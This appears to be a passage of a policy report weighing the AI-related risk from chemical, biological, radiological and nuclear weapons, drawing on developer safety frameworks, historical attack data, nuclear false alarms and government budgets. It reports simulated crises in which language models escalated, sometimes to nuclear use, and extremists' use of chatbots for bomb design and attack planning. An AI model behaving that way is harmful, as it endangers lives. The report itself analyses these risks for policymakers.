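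Companies also consider what their competitors have released. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats a release as less likely to add risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. OpenAI would relax its requirements in such a case only if the overall risk did not rise meaningfully, and it would have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Google's reasoning is sensible for one release, but if every company followed it, each release could look harmless while the total help available to attackers, which governments have to defend against, kept growing.

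### Which weapons the companies track

OpenAI has changed its list the most. A trial version of its framework put chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats in a single tracked category. The 2025 version tracks only biological and chemical threats, and moves nuclear and radiological ones to a list for further research. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what existing tools allow, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

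OpenAI says it moved nuclear weapons to a different risk category because the expertise needed to make one that works is extensive and classified, fissile material and special equipment are hard to get, and nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The company still builds safeguards against requests for help with these weapons and tests whether its models refuse such requests.

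The shortage of fissile material is evidence that AI adds little to the risk of a new nuclear weapon, but secrecy is evidence only that OpenAI can't measure what AI adds. An official who doesn't find nuclear weapons on the list of tracked categories could easily take the lack of a measurement as evidence that the risk is small.

These reasons apply even less to radiological weapons, because the material is much easier to get. OpenAI calls the radiological risk related but distinct, and says it will study nuclear risks first because they are likely to be much more severe. That is a fair argument about harm, since the framework defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Many radiological attacks and most chemical ones would fall short of that.

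OpenAI still tracks chemical weapons, but it gives priority to biological tests because biological threats could do more harm. It uses the results of those tests to decide whether a model has reached a threshold for the whole biological and chemical category. If a model improved quickly at chemistry but slowly at biology, these tests might miss the improvement in chemistry.

The legal requirements are broader. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with Californian and European rules, covers all four CBRN threats. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. A company may name a threat in a compliance document without testing for it as thoroughly as it tests for biological threats.

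Google has kept all four weapon types together. A model reaches Google's critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026, Google added a lower level for models that create a material risk of CBRN attacks causing significant but not severe harm. This helps with ranking because the lower level could cover the smaller chemical and radiological attacks that a severe-harm threshold leaves out. But each level covers all four weapons, so if Google announced that a model had reached one, a government would still need to find out which weapon was responsible before deciding what to fund.

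According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Anthropic's safety levels depend partly on what a model can do across all four CBRN fields. But Anthropic distinguishes between known and novel weapons only for chemical and biological ones.

Much of this testing focuses on people with few resources or little training. Weapons specialists expect states and people with intermediate skills to gain more from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the question of who gains most as unresolved, but Hong and colleagues point out that people who already know a subject can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, which is a reason to take the specialists seriously. Beginners are also much easier to recruit for a trial than weapons scientists, so the published trials may mainly measure how much AI helps the people who benefit least from it.

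### Nuclear testing and simulated crises

Governments can overcome some of the secrecy by testing models in classified settings. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, has tested Anthropic's models this way, because its specialists can recognise answers that come too close to secret knowledge. The results help a developer decide what to block, but they add little to public comparisons of nuclear and biological uplift because the details stay classified.

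Tests of what a model knows about nuclear weapons also don't cover the use of AI in early warning and command, the nuclear risk that most concerns weapons specialists. The closest public tests are simulated crises in which language models play the leaders of rival states and researchers record their actions. In some of these simulations, models have escalated the conflict, occasionally as far as using nuclear weapons.

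Such results are a good argument against giving a language model control of a nuclear arsenal. They are much weaker evidence about the systems that armed forces are considering, which would assist human officers. The model's choices may also depend on how the researchers describe the crisis and which actions they allow. A more informative experiment would resemble the laboratory trial, with officers judging the same ambiguous warnings with or without AI advice. The researchers would count how often each group mistook a false alarm for an attack. This would measure the error rate per alarm, but a government would also need to know how often alarms occur and what other checks could prevent a mistake from leading to a launch.

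### Whether the most tested threat looks the largest

Hersman and Nelson argue that developers and researchers focus too much on the scenario of a lone terrorist using AI to make a pandemic virus. They think this neglects states and organised groups, as well as chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread from person to person. These other weapons require different technical steps, so a test about viruses is a poor guide to whether AI could help make them. Hersman and Nelson point out that some companies publish tests on pandemics without detailing whether the same models could help with a chemical attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that chemical risks have received less evaluation than biological ones.

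This is a serious objection to using biological tests as a stand-in for chemical ones, but how serious depends on whether models tend to improve at both subjects together. Companies could find out fairly cheaply by running benchmarks in both subjects on the same series of models. If the scores rose together, one test might be enough to measure knowledge of both subjects, though laboratory skills would need separate study.

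Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, describe a similar problem in American regulation. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI cited CBRN and cyber dangers, but based its threshold on the amount of computation used to train a model, which officials can count. Gupta and Reddie argue that such measures draw policymakers' attention to some risks and away from others, and that small specialised systems far below the threshold can be dangerous. They take their main examples from conventional warfare, such as the small models that Ukrainian forces run on modest hardware, and do not show that uneven testing of CBRN risks has changed a budget.

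Their point about specialised systems does apply to biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found that 23% of the best-performing AI tools for biology had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. A government that looked only at tests of chatbots could therefore overlook part of both the biological and the chemical threat.

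Testing can make a threat look smaller. The laboratory trial led more forecasters to lower their estimates of biological risk than to raise them. Nobody has had a comparable reason to revise estimates for chemical or radiological weapons. This uneven testing makes the ranking unreliable, because the biological estimate is based on experiments while the others are still mostly opinion.

Biology probably deserves the largest share of the testing, despite the complaint about unequal attention. Biological materials are easier to get than fissile material, much information about biology is public, and a contagious disease can spread beyond the people first infected. Research on whether AI can help design nuclear weapons is also less likely to change a decision if the lack of material would stop the attacker anyway.

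Chemical weapons are also comparatively accessible, so the case for ranking biological weapons above them depends mainly on contagion. Contagion justifies more testing for diseases that spread, but gives little reason for more testing for toxins or for agents that don't pass between people. The reason for giving radiological weapons low priority has to be that they would probably kill fewer people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups biological and chemical risks in one section, which makes sense when the concern is access to materials and information, but that grouping gives no basis for ranking the two against accidental nuclear escalation.

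Hersman and Nelson want governments and companies to form joint teams whose members have security clearances. The teams would combine government intelligence on state and terrorist threats with the companies' technical knowledge and data on suspicious users, so they could test for chemical and nuclear risks that neither side can assess alone. They would need people who understand both AI and weapons. Few people do, so each new test has to be worth more than the other work those specialists would have done.

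## What past attacks and weapons programmes show

Tests of AI models measure what people can do with AI help, but not what attackers choose to do. The best evidence of attackers' choices is the record of past attacks, nearly all of which happened before capable chatbots existed.

| Attack | Weapon | Deaths | Others harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Matsumoto, Japan, 1994 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 8 | Hundreds |
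| Aum Shinrikyo, Tokyo subway, 1995 | Sarin | 13 or 14 | Thousands sought treatment |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Anthrax spores | 5 | 17 ill |
| Syrian government forces, Ghouta, 2013 | Sarin | Several hundred to over 1,400 | Thousands |
| Syrian government forces, Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Sarin | About 90 | Hundreds |
| Russian forces, Ukraine, since 2022 | Chloropicrin and other irritants | At least 3 | Over 2,500 reported symptoms |

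Syria's government denied these attacks, and Russia denies using chemical weapons in Ukraine. The highest figure for Ghouta comes from the American government, and the figures for Ukraine come from Dutch and Ukrainian officials in 2025. Chloropicrin is a choking irritant that armies first used in the First World War. Armies mainly use it to drive soldiers out of trenches into the path of ordinary weapons, so the number of deaths from the gas itself understates its effect.

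Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had money, laboratories and trained scientists. It released anthrax bacteria and botulinum toxin several times in the early 1990s without causing any known deaths. It killed people with sarin instead. The anthrax letters are the main example of a biological attack that succeeded. The Federal Bureau of Investigation concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and outside reviewers later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the bureau was right, a highly trained insider carried out the most lethal biological attack in recent American history.

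Other known biological attempts have killed very few people. In 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill but nobody died. Many other cases involve ricin, a plant toxin. CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026) lists the 1978 assassination of the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov in London, poisoned letters to politicians, and arrests for possession. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an Indian research institute's count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s. None caused mass casualties, generally because the attackers' preparations were crude.

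### What the Maryland data count

The fullest public record of attacks by groups and individuals comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Binder and Ackerman introduced an earlier version in *Pick Your POICN* (2021), where they complained that most research on CBRN terrorism relied on theory or a handful of famous cases. The version described in *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) contains 593 events from 1990 to 2024 with a known or possible ideological motive. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and the rest were plots that never reached an attempt.

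Chemical agents were used in about 237 of the attacks (83.5%), or nearly seven a year. Biological agents were used in 28, or fewer than one a year. Radiological attacks made up 1.7%, and the last was in 2009. None of the attacks used a nuclear weapon, although 3% of all events involved attempts to acquire nuclear material. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the data has used a toxin, which cannot spread from person to person.

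A government preparing for the next attack would therefore put chemical weapons first. But the attacks in the data injured at least 5,845 people and killed only 546 that START could confirm, or about 16 a year worldwide. By the highest estimate, Syrian forces killed more than twice that many in one night at Ghouta. START excludes that attack because a state carried it out.

The figures also vary widely around these averages. Aum Shinrikyo accounts for a surge in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq for another in 2007, and Islamic State for a third from 2014 to 2017. The number of events has generally fallen since about 2000, and all the attacks recorded since 2021 took place in Ukraine and Russia. At least 43% of all attacks happened where an insurgency was under way. Binder argues that analysts have been wrong to group insurgents with terrorists, because insurgents often have more resources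 and a safer place to work. For a defence ministry, chemical attack is therefore partly a problem of protecting soldiers abroad, while an interior ministry in a peaceful country faces a much lower rate of attack.

START began a separate database for attacks with purely criminal motives. Its 71 events, mostly from 2014 to 2023, caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Chemicals were again the most common weapon, and lone individuals carried out 87% of the events. In one case, a criminal group released chloropicrin in Hawaiian nightclubs five times. Binder also found 12 individuals whose plots had each killed five or more people, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. Officials who look only for ideological groups, or only for trained scientists, could miss such people.

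### What the data leave out

START's data include foiled and abandoned plots that became public. START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction* counts 308 of them, slightly more than the number of attacks. The data omit plots that police or intelligence agencies stopped in secret. Many known plots were discovered through chance encounters with police, and Binder thinks the public record understates how many were stopped through electronic surveillance. The data also depend on which countries publish court records. The United States accounts for 21% of events, and almost all of China's events come from a single official report about one group in 1998.

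Binder concludes that violent groups generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. This is plausible, but START's database of attackers records the education of only 148 of its 541 people. Of those 148, 54 had some postgraduate study. That share may be inflated if people with degrees attract more detailed press reports. Either way, the data are a weak basis for assuming that future attackers will be beginners.

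Secret state programmes are a bigger omission. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its programme. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the true cause until 1992. Until then, an analyst counting confirmed cases would have found no deaths from Soviet biological weapons.

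The starting date can also change the ranking. Chemical weapons rank first by deaths since 1990, but nuclear weapons rank first by a wide margin if the count starts in 1945, because the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people. A count starting in the 1930s would include Japan's biological attacks on China, which by some estimates killed hundreds of thousands of people.

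### How little an absence of disasters proves

No biological attack in START's 35 years of data killed even 100 people. If the yearly probability of an attack that large were as high as 8%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 35 years. So the record rules out a large biological attack every few years, but it is consistent with one every 20 years or one every 10,000. The same calculation for the 28 biological attempts gives an upper limit of about 10% for the chance that an attempt causes mass deaths. That limit assumes that the next attempt will resemble the earlier ones, most of which were by people with little skill.

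From about 237 recorded chemical attacks, officials can see which targets attackers choose, how many people usually need treatment, and whether the rate is rising. A health department can use this to decide how much antidote to store. It has no comparable basis for deciding how much to spend on defending against a contagious agent that no terrorist group has successfully used.

### Nuclear false alarms

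The useful evidence about accidental nuclear war comes from near misses. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, and screens at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles.

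On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm.

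AI might have helped in both cases, for example by recognising exercise data or comparing several sensors at once. But a model that learns from past data may handle an unfamiliar pattern badly, and the Soviet designers had not foreseen the pattern that caused their false alarm. Petrov also relied on knowledge from outside the system about how a real attack would probably begin.

The checks prevent mistaken launches much more reliably if they fail independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that a serious false alarm occurs once in ten years, and that each of two independent checks fails to catch 1 in 100 of them. The chance of a mistaken launch is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000 a year. If both checks come to rely on the same AI model and always fail together, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. Even if the model made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance would be 1 in 10,000, still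 ten times higher than with independent checks.

These alarms are the historical evidence most relevant to AI in early warning, but two cases are not enough to estimate a reliable yearly rate. The public knows about them because governments or former officers disclosed them, and other nuclear states may have kept similar alarms secret. They are more useful for identifying which checks worked than for estimating how often checks will be needed.

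### AI in actual plots

Few cases of AI use in CBRN plots have been documented, and the evidence for them is weak. The clearest comes from India, where police arrested a doctor and two other men in November 2025 over an alleged plot to poison people in public places with ricin. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports investigators' claim that the doctor had turned his home in Hyderabad into a secret laboratory under the guidance of a handler linked to Islamic State. Alexe cites an assessment by Indago Technologies, a private firm, that the doctor used search engines and at least one AI chatbot to look up chemicals and suppliers. He had not isolated the toxin. The newspaper's account of the charges does not mention AI, and nothing published shows that the chatbot gave him information he could not have found with a search engine.

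A Brazilian case from June 2026 is even weaker evidence. Daily Pakistan's *Man arrested for Planning Son's Murder using ChatGPT* reports that investigators accuse a man of discussing attacks with ChatGPT and looking for information about poisons, including ricin. OpenAI reportedly alerted the American authorities. The man denies intending to harm his son, and prosecutors had not charged him when a court released him in August. Investigators said OpenAI gave them his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, nobody can judge whether the model helped him.

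Attackers use chatbots for conventional violence. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, examines twelve violent plots that involved chatbots. The Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich carried out 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province, according to Ingram's *The Handler Was the App*. The interviewees described using AI for bomb design, weapons repairs and logistics. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich saying that this use "remains conventional", though some members told her that their group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

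One of her examples shows the limits of advice. Fighters used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so they could cross trenches. Eighteen died in training, and eight made the jump.

It is still unclear whether AI gives plotters anything new. A researcher at Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, raised this question with the German broadcaster DW, which noted that bomb-making instructions are already fairly easy to find online. Extremists also circulate ready-made ricin instructions. The leader of a white supremacist group admitted sending some to followers, along with bomb-making instructions, according to MCAC's *Leader of white supremacist group pleads guilty to soliciting hate crimes* (2025).

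### Why attackers keep to familiar weapons

Broekaret and Clarke's *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* describes political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists usually adopt new technologies that are cheap, simple, easy to hide and available off the shelf. A chatbot fits this description well, but a biological weapon does not. An extremist might therefore readily adopt AI and use it to plan a shooting rather than a biological attack.

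Abandoned plots show the same pattern. START knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, and at least 12 of these led to a conventional plot. In Britain in 2016, a couple planned a ricin attack and then switched to a bomb. Plotters can also move from conventional weapons to CBRN ones. In 2017, an Islamic State cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan, tried and failed to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then returned to chemicals before police stopped it. In 2026, American prosecutors charged a man with possessing ricin who had already been convicted over a 2012 bomb plot. WHIO-TV's *Ohio man with prior terrorism conviction accused of possessing deadly toxin* (2026) reported the charge and did not mention any role for AI.

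If stricter controls make a group abandon a chemical plot and build a bomb instead, the government has lowered its CBRN risk without necessarily saving anyone. Binder raises the possibility that a government might prefer not to divert some plotters, because a clumsy CBRN plot may be less likely to succeed than a conventional one. Not diverting them would be dangerous if they were pursuing a contagious agent, but such substitution is a reason to judge a measure against one weapon by its effect on deaths from all weapons.

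### The case against planning around AI-enabled bioweapons

Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, argue that speculation about AI-enabled biological weapons is drawing attention away from threats that already exist. April Arnold has worked on American arms control for 15 years, and Al Mauroni on military chemical and biological defence for 40. They reason that if defence planners add hypothetical weapons to their list while the budget stays the same, they have less to spend on protection against the weapons that armies already have. They also assume that recent use and known programmes are a better guide to the next attack than demonstrations of what might be possible.

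Some analysts point to Russia's use of chloropicrin and to what they call a fundamental rethinking of biological warfare by the Chinese military. They also note that after the attacks of September 2001, people without weapons expertise promoted untested scenarios, and that American forces then found no unconventional weapons in Iraq. The Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for 20 years, despite the alarm over Iraq and Syria. The analysts criticise officials for using the vague word "biothreat" to spend defence money on natural disease, and the government for closing offices where specialists could have challenged weak claims.

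They accept that worries about AI and biology may be valid, but insist that these should not replace concern about existing threats until a threat assessment or decision framework "beyond proof of concept" supports them. They want historical data to be central to policy, and suggest that private companies help pay for START's database, which the American government stopped funding in 2024.

The demand for better assessment is sound, but there is little evidence that AI is displacing other threats. The budget has been flat for 20 years, and chatbots became a concern only late in that period, so AI can't explain most of the stagnation. Arnold and Mauroni do not identify a programme that lost money to AI-related biodefence, or say what result would count as going beyond proof of concept. Because the law limits realistic tests, a strict version of their standard might be impossible to meet before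 an attack.

### The case for acting before an attack

Those who want early action reply that technology is now lowering the barriers that explain this record. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which attributes the limited success of past biological attacks to the difficulty of the work. He warns that this history gives a false sense of security as synthetic biology advances and automated laboratories carry out experiments for remote customers. He also quotes three writers, two of them from RAND, who think the remaining barriers are "falling apart". The research network GNET says that a model, unlike a printed manual, can diagnose problems and guide an inexperienced user through them.

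If attackers avoided weapons of mass destruction because of the difficulty, their preference for bombs is also weaker evidence of what they would choose in future. People choose weapons partly by what they think they can make work. A group that rejected biological weapons in 2015 because no member had the skills might decide differently with a capable adviser, even if its aims had not changed.

An increase in risk would also be slow to show up in the record. START's data contain about 0.8 biological attempts a year. If AI raised the chance that each one causes mass deaths tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, there would still be a 92% chance of ten years without such an attack, so the first clear evidence of the increase might be an attack that causes mass deaths.

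The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the evidence dilemma. Governments that act early may waste money on measures that don't work or aren't needed, while those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when the harm comes. Delay is especially harmful when a step can't be reversed or a defence takes years to build. If a company releases a dangerous model for anyone to download, no government can recall every copy. A vaccine factory that takes five years to build will be little help in an outbreak that starts before it is finished.

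The argument from delay is a strong reason not to treat the lack of attacks as proof of safety, but it does not establish that AI has raised the risk tenfold, or at all. Hiebert goes too far when he concludes from Casagrande's White House demonstration that anyone with an internet connection can now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. An expert ran that demonstration, and the laboratory trial of novices does not support his claim. The argument from delay also applies to almost any imagined catastrophe, so a government still needs some evidence to decide which ones to spend money on.

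### What neither side has tested

Much of the dispute depends on why attackers have avoided biological weapons. If they mainly lacked knowledge, AI could lead to many more attempts. If they lacked hands-on skill, the speed at which automated laboratories spread would matter more. If bombs and guns already served their purposes, better advice from AI would change little. Arnold and Mauroni treat past choices as a guide to future ones without showing which explanation is right, and their opponents assume that difficulty was the main reason attackers avoided these weapons.

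Researchers could learn more from failed plots. From interviews and court files, they might be able to tell whether plotters gave up because they could not follow the instructions, could not get materials, feared arrest or preferred a bomb. They could also check whether recent plotters who used AI got further than earlier ones who didn't. Binder wants more research of this kind, especially on how terrorists choose their weapons. Such research would give governments evidence before an attack succeeds, as the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 did for nuclear warning. But START's latest update takes its event data only to June 2024, and according to Arnold and Mauroni its team no longer has the money to maintain the database, so the public record is weakest for the years in which AI might have begun to make a difference.

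## What national budgets and offices reveal about priorities

Budgets and staffing are a useful check on official strategies, because a government can call every threat a priority but has limited money and specialists. Arnold and Mauroni complain that American strategies express more concern about unconventional weapons than the budget reflects. The US government publishes enough figures to test part of that complaint, although it divides the work among at least five departments and lists much of it by task instead of by weapon.

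### American and British spending

The Pentagon's chemical and biological defence programme develops detectors, protective equipment and medical treatments for the armed forces. For fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, the administration requested $272.9 million for prototypes, according to *Chemical and Biological Defense Program*, an entry in HigherGov's database of government spending. Other HigherGov entries list $247.0 million for advanced technology, $79.1 million for upgrading existing equipment, $67.3 million for management and $36.6 million for basic research. These five lines total about $703 million, but the whole programme is larger because it also includes applied research, procurement and engineering development. The request for engineering development alone was $270.3 million in fiscal 2025, according to HigherGov.

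The table sets this partial figure beside other American spending.

| Programme | Fiscal year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological defence for the armed forces (five lines only) | 2026, requested | $703 million |
| Destruction of chemical munitions (research account only) | 2027, requested | $56 million |
| Nuclear non-proliferation work of the National Nuclear Security Administration | 2024, enacted | $2.58 billion |
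| Development, purchase and stockpiling of medical countermeasures | 2024, enacted | $2.82 billion |
| Cooperative Threat Reduction, which secures or destroys dangerous materials abroad | 2024, enacted | $351 million |
| Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles | 2027, requested | $16.1 billion |

The rows cover different years, and Congress may change the requests, so only the large differences are informative. The medical figure combines $1.015 billion for developing vaccines and drugs, $825 million for Project BioShield and $980 million for the national stockpile. Much of that money also pays for protection against natural pandemics. The non-proliferation figure covers radioactive sources as well as fissile material.

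Nuclear weapons receive the most money by a wide margin if deterrence counts as a defence against them. The submarine figure, from the Arms Control Association's *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*, is about 23 times the total of the five budget lines for chemical and biological defence. But a new submarine does not prevent a false alarm in an early-warning system. Without the submarines, nuclear and biological spending are similar. Chemical defence is hard to rank because the Pentagon divides its programme into portfolios such as "understand", "protect" and "mitigate", and a detector or suit may work against both chemical and biological agents.

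The Pentagon also plans mainly around states. In its 2026 budget request, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) quoted an intelligence assessment that China's nuclear weapons directly threaten the United States and that China probably has capabilities relevant to chemical and biological warfare. AI companies, by contrast, focus their tests on novices.

Britain's published spending follows a similar order. When the government issued its biological security strategy in 2023, it put the supporting spending at about £1.5 billion a year. In 2025 it committed £15 billion to its nuclear warhead programme over the current parliament, which is at least £3 billion a year if the parliament runs for five years. Warheads alone get about twice as much as biological security, even though the public risk register ranks pandemics among the gravest dangers and does not score a nuclear attack on Britain.

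### Has American chemical and biological defence been flat for twenty years?

Arnold and Mauroni say the Pentagon's chemical and biological defence budget has stayed flat, but they give no yearly figures and don't say whether they adjusted for inflation. American consumer prices rose by roughly 60% between 2006 and 2026. If the budget stayed the same in dollars, it now buys more than a third less than it did in 2006, whereas if it kept up with prices, it has grown by about 60% in dollars.

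In both cases, the programme's share of defence spending has fallen. The Pentagon's total budget nearly doubled over the same period, to about $1 trillion in fiscal 2026, and the request for 2027 is $1.45 trillion (Department of War, 2026). The five lines in the 2026 request come to about 0.07% of that year's total. If the missing lines doubled the amount, the share would still be only 0.14%.

The claim is plausible, but budget requests for one or two years can't confirm a twenty-year trend. A proper test would use the amounts Congress enacted each year, adjust them for inflation and separate emergency money from the regular budget. It would also track programmes that moved between accounts, since a transfer can look like a cut in one budget and an increase in another.

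### Why the largest budget may not be the highest priority

Spending can fall because a programme has succeeded, rather than because the government has stopped worrying about the threat. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists $754.8 million for the research account for destroying chemical munitions in fiscal 2025, $210.0 million in 2026 and a request of $56.0 million for 2027, a fall of 93% in two years. The United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in July 2023, and closing the plants costs less than running them.

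Defences also differ in cost for reasons unrelated to the size of the threat. A hotline between two capitals costs very little and might prevent a nuclear war, while a submarine costs billions. A government could consider the hotline more valuable and still spend thousands of times as much on the submarine.

Much of this year's spending also results from decisions made long ago. The Arms Control Association attributes the rise in the nuclear weapons budget to modernisation programmes that are entering full production. The Navy expects to spend $146.4 billion building its 12 Columbia-class submarines, which it began planning long before ChatGPT was released. Cancelling a half-built submarine would waste money already spent and eliminate jobs, so contractors, unions and local members of Congress have reasons to defend it. Disease surveillance has fewer such defenders because its benefits are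 spread across the country and most people never notice them.

Secrecy also makes published budgets an incomplete guide to priorities. The United States publishes the total budget for its national intelligence programme but not the share spent on monitoring foreign weapons programmes. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a large secret effort against biological weapons exists alongside a small public one.

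In 2025 and 2026 the American government made several decisions about the offices that specialise in weapons of mass destruction. New decisions like these are easier to interpret than old budget totals.

### The Homeland Security office

The Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which wrote the 2024 study of AI and CBRN threats, no longer exists as a separate body. The Department of Homeland Security created it in 2018 by combining two older offices. It had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*. Congress needed to renew the office's legal authority in 2023, but the renewal stalled in the Senate. A February 2026 House bill to extend that authority went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 7512 (119th)* (2026).

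Congress then took the opposite course in the department's 2026 funding act, which the House passed on 30 April. Fedbudgetguy, a newsletter on federal spending, lists the office under that act as "no longer a separate entity". Coyle (2026) reports in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* that the law dispersed the office's functions, money and staff within the department. Training went to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and the equipment and staff that scan cargo for radiation went to Customs and Border Protection. A civil service coordinator replaced the assistant secretary who had run the office.

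Coyle thinks some of these moves make sense. Border officers already work at the ports where the scanners are, and FEMA already runs much of the department's training. But he expects a coordinator to have much less influence than an assistant secretary, and wants Congress to rewrite the law that still describes the old office.

The moves also make each function depend on its new agency's funding. A bill summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats listed $38 million for radiation detection systems transferred to Customs and Border Protection, but the act that passed in April left out that agency's funding because of an unrelated dispute over immigration enforcement. HSToday's *Trump FY2027 Budget Proposes Record Homeland Security Boost, $1.5T Defense Spending Surge* reports that the president's 2027 budget would cut $1.3 billion from FEMA's non-disaster grants and eliminate the National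 Domestic Preparedness Consortium, a group of centres that train emergency workers.

The same proposal would reunite parts of the old office inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The new unit would handle research, policy and the monitoring of biological threats. It would keep BioWatch, which samples city air for dangerous agents, and Securing the Cities, which helps local police detect radioactive material. Congress would have to approve the plan, which would also cut the agency's budget by $707 million. In July 2026, the White House budget office still listed research funds under the old office's name (OMB, 2026).

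Congress's choice is better evidence of priorities than the president's. According to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report, Congress resisted many of the administration's plans for the department but agreed to dismantle this office. Lawmakers defended grant programmes and oversight rules, and evidently cared less about keeping a single office for these weapons.

### The intelligence centre and the FBI

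The National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center coordinated intelligence on the spread of weapons of mass destruction and on foreign biological threats. It was part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%* reported that the National Intelligence Council and another directorate would take over the centre's functions. In its *Fact Sheet*, ODNI argued that the centre was redundant because the council already monitored these weapons, and that global health lay well outside ODNI's core mission. It expected the change to save about $29 million a year, roughly 4% of the $700 million it hoped to save overall.

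The Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) had proposed transferring the centre, but the law of 18 December 2025 ordered the director to terminate it within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The text in Counsel Stack's *National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center* shows that the duties passed to the director in a weaker form. The director is to support efforts to "prevent and halt" proliferation, which had been the centre's own task. Congress also deleted the requirement for a primary government organisation to bring together intelligence on proliferation. It kept the duty to lead intelligence work on biosecurity, despite ODNI's complaint about global health.

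The FBI has lowered the rank of its unit for weapons of mass destruction. It created a Weapons of Mass Destruction Directorate under an assistant director in July 2006, according to ScienceBlog's *Identifying the Vulnerabilities* (2016). In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the FBI (2026) describes a Weapons of Mass Destruction Program within its Counterterrorism Division. The organisation chart in the Justice Department's *Federal Bureau of Investigation* shows no separate directorate. The programme still investigates threats and combines scientific advice with intelligence.

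The bureau's spending on counterterrorism and counterintelligence, which includes the programme, would rise from $4.19 billion to $5.03 billion. The FBI requests increases under 11 headings, none of which is for weapons of mass destruction. Some of the $166.1 million for counterterrorism, which the bureau links to security for the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles, may pay for work on these weapons. Krishnamoorthi (2025), a Democratic member of Congress, accused the bureau in December of moving national security staff to immigration enforcement. If he is right, budget totals overstate the time agents spend on terrorism and weapons.

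There is a reasonable argument for each merger. For example, most plots by small groups to use these weapons are terrorist plots, so the FBI's specialists may work better alongside its terrorism investigators. But each of the three changes removed a senior official whose main job was to advocate for this work. The changes also make it harder to rank threats, because a border agency will compare radiation scanners with other border equipment but doesn't have to compare them with vaccines.

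The decline started well before the current administration. Arnold and Mauroni note that Congress ended an annual report on counterproliferation programmes in 2013 and that the Pentagon closed an advisory committee on threat reduction in 2019. A yearly conference that brought technical and policy staff together lost momentum after a change of organiser in 2018 and ended after 2023. Arnold and Mauroni want the assistant secretary of defence for nuclear deterrence and chemical and biological defence to champion the subject, but that official is also responsible for nuclear programmes with vastly larger budgets.

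### The AI institutes and the pull of cyber security

Governments have created new offices to test AI models. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for risks to national security. The department named cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of those risks. It did not name nuclear or radiological weapons, though a task force that the institute set up with other departments in 2024 had covered them. Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024.

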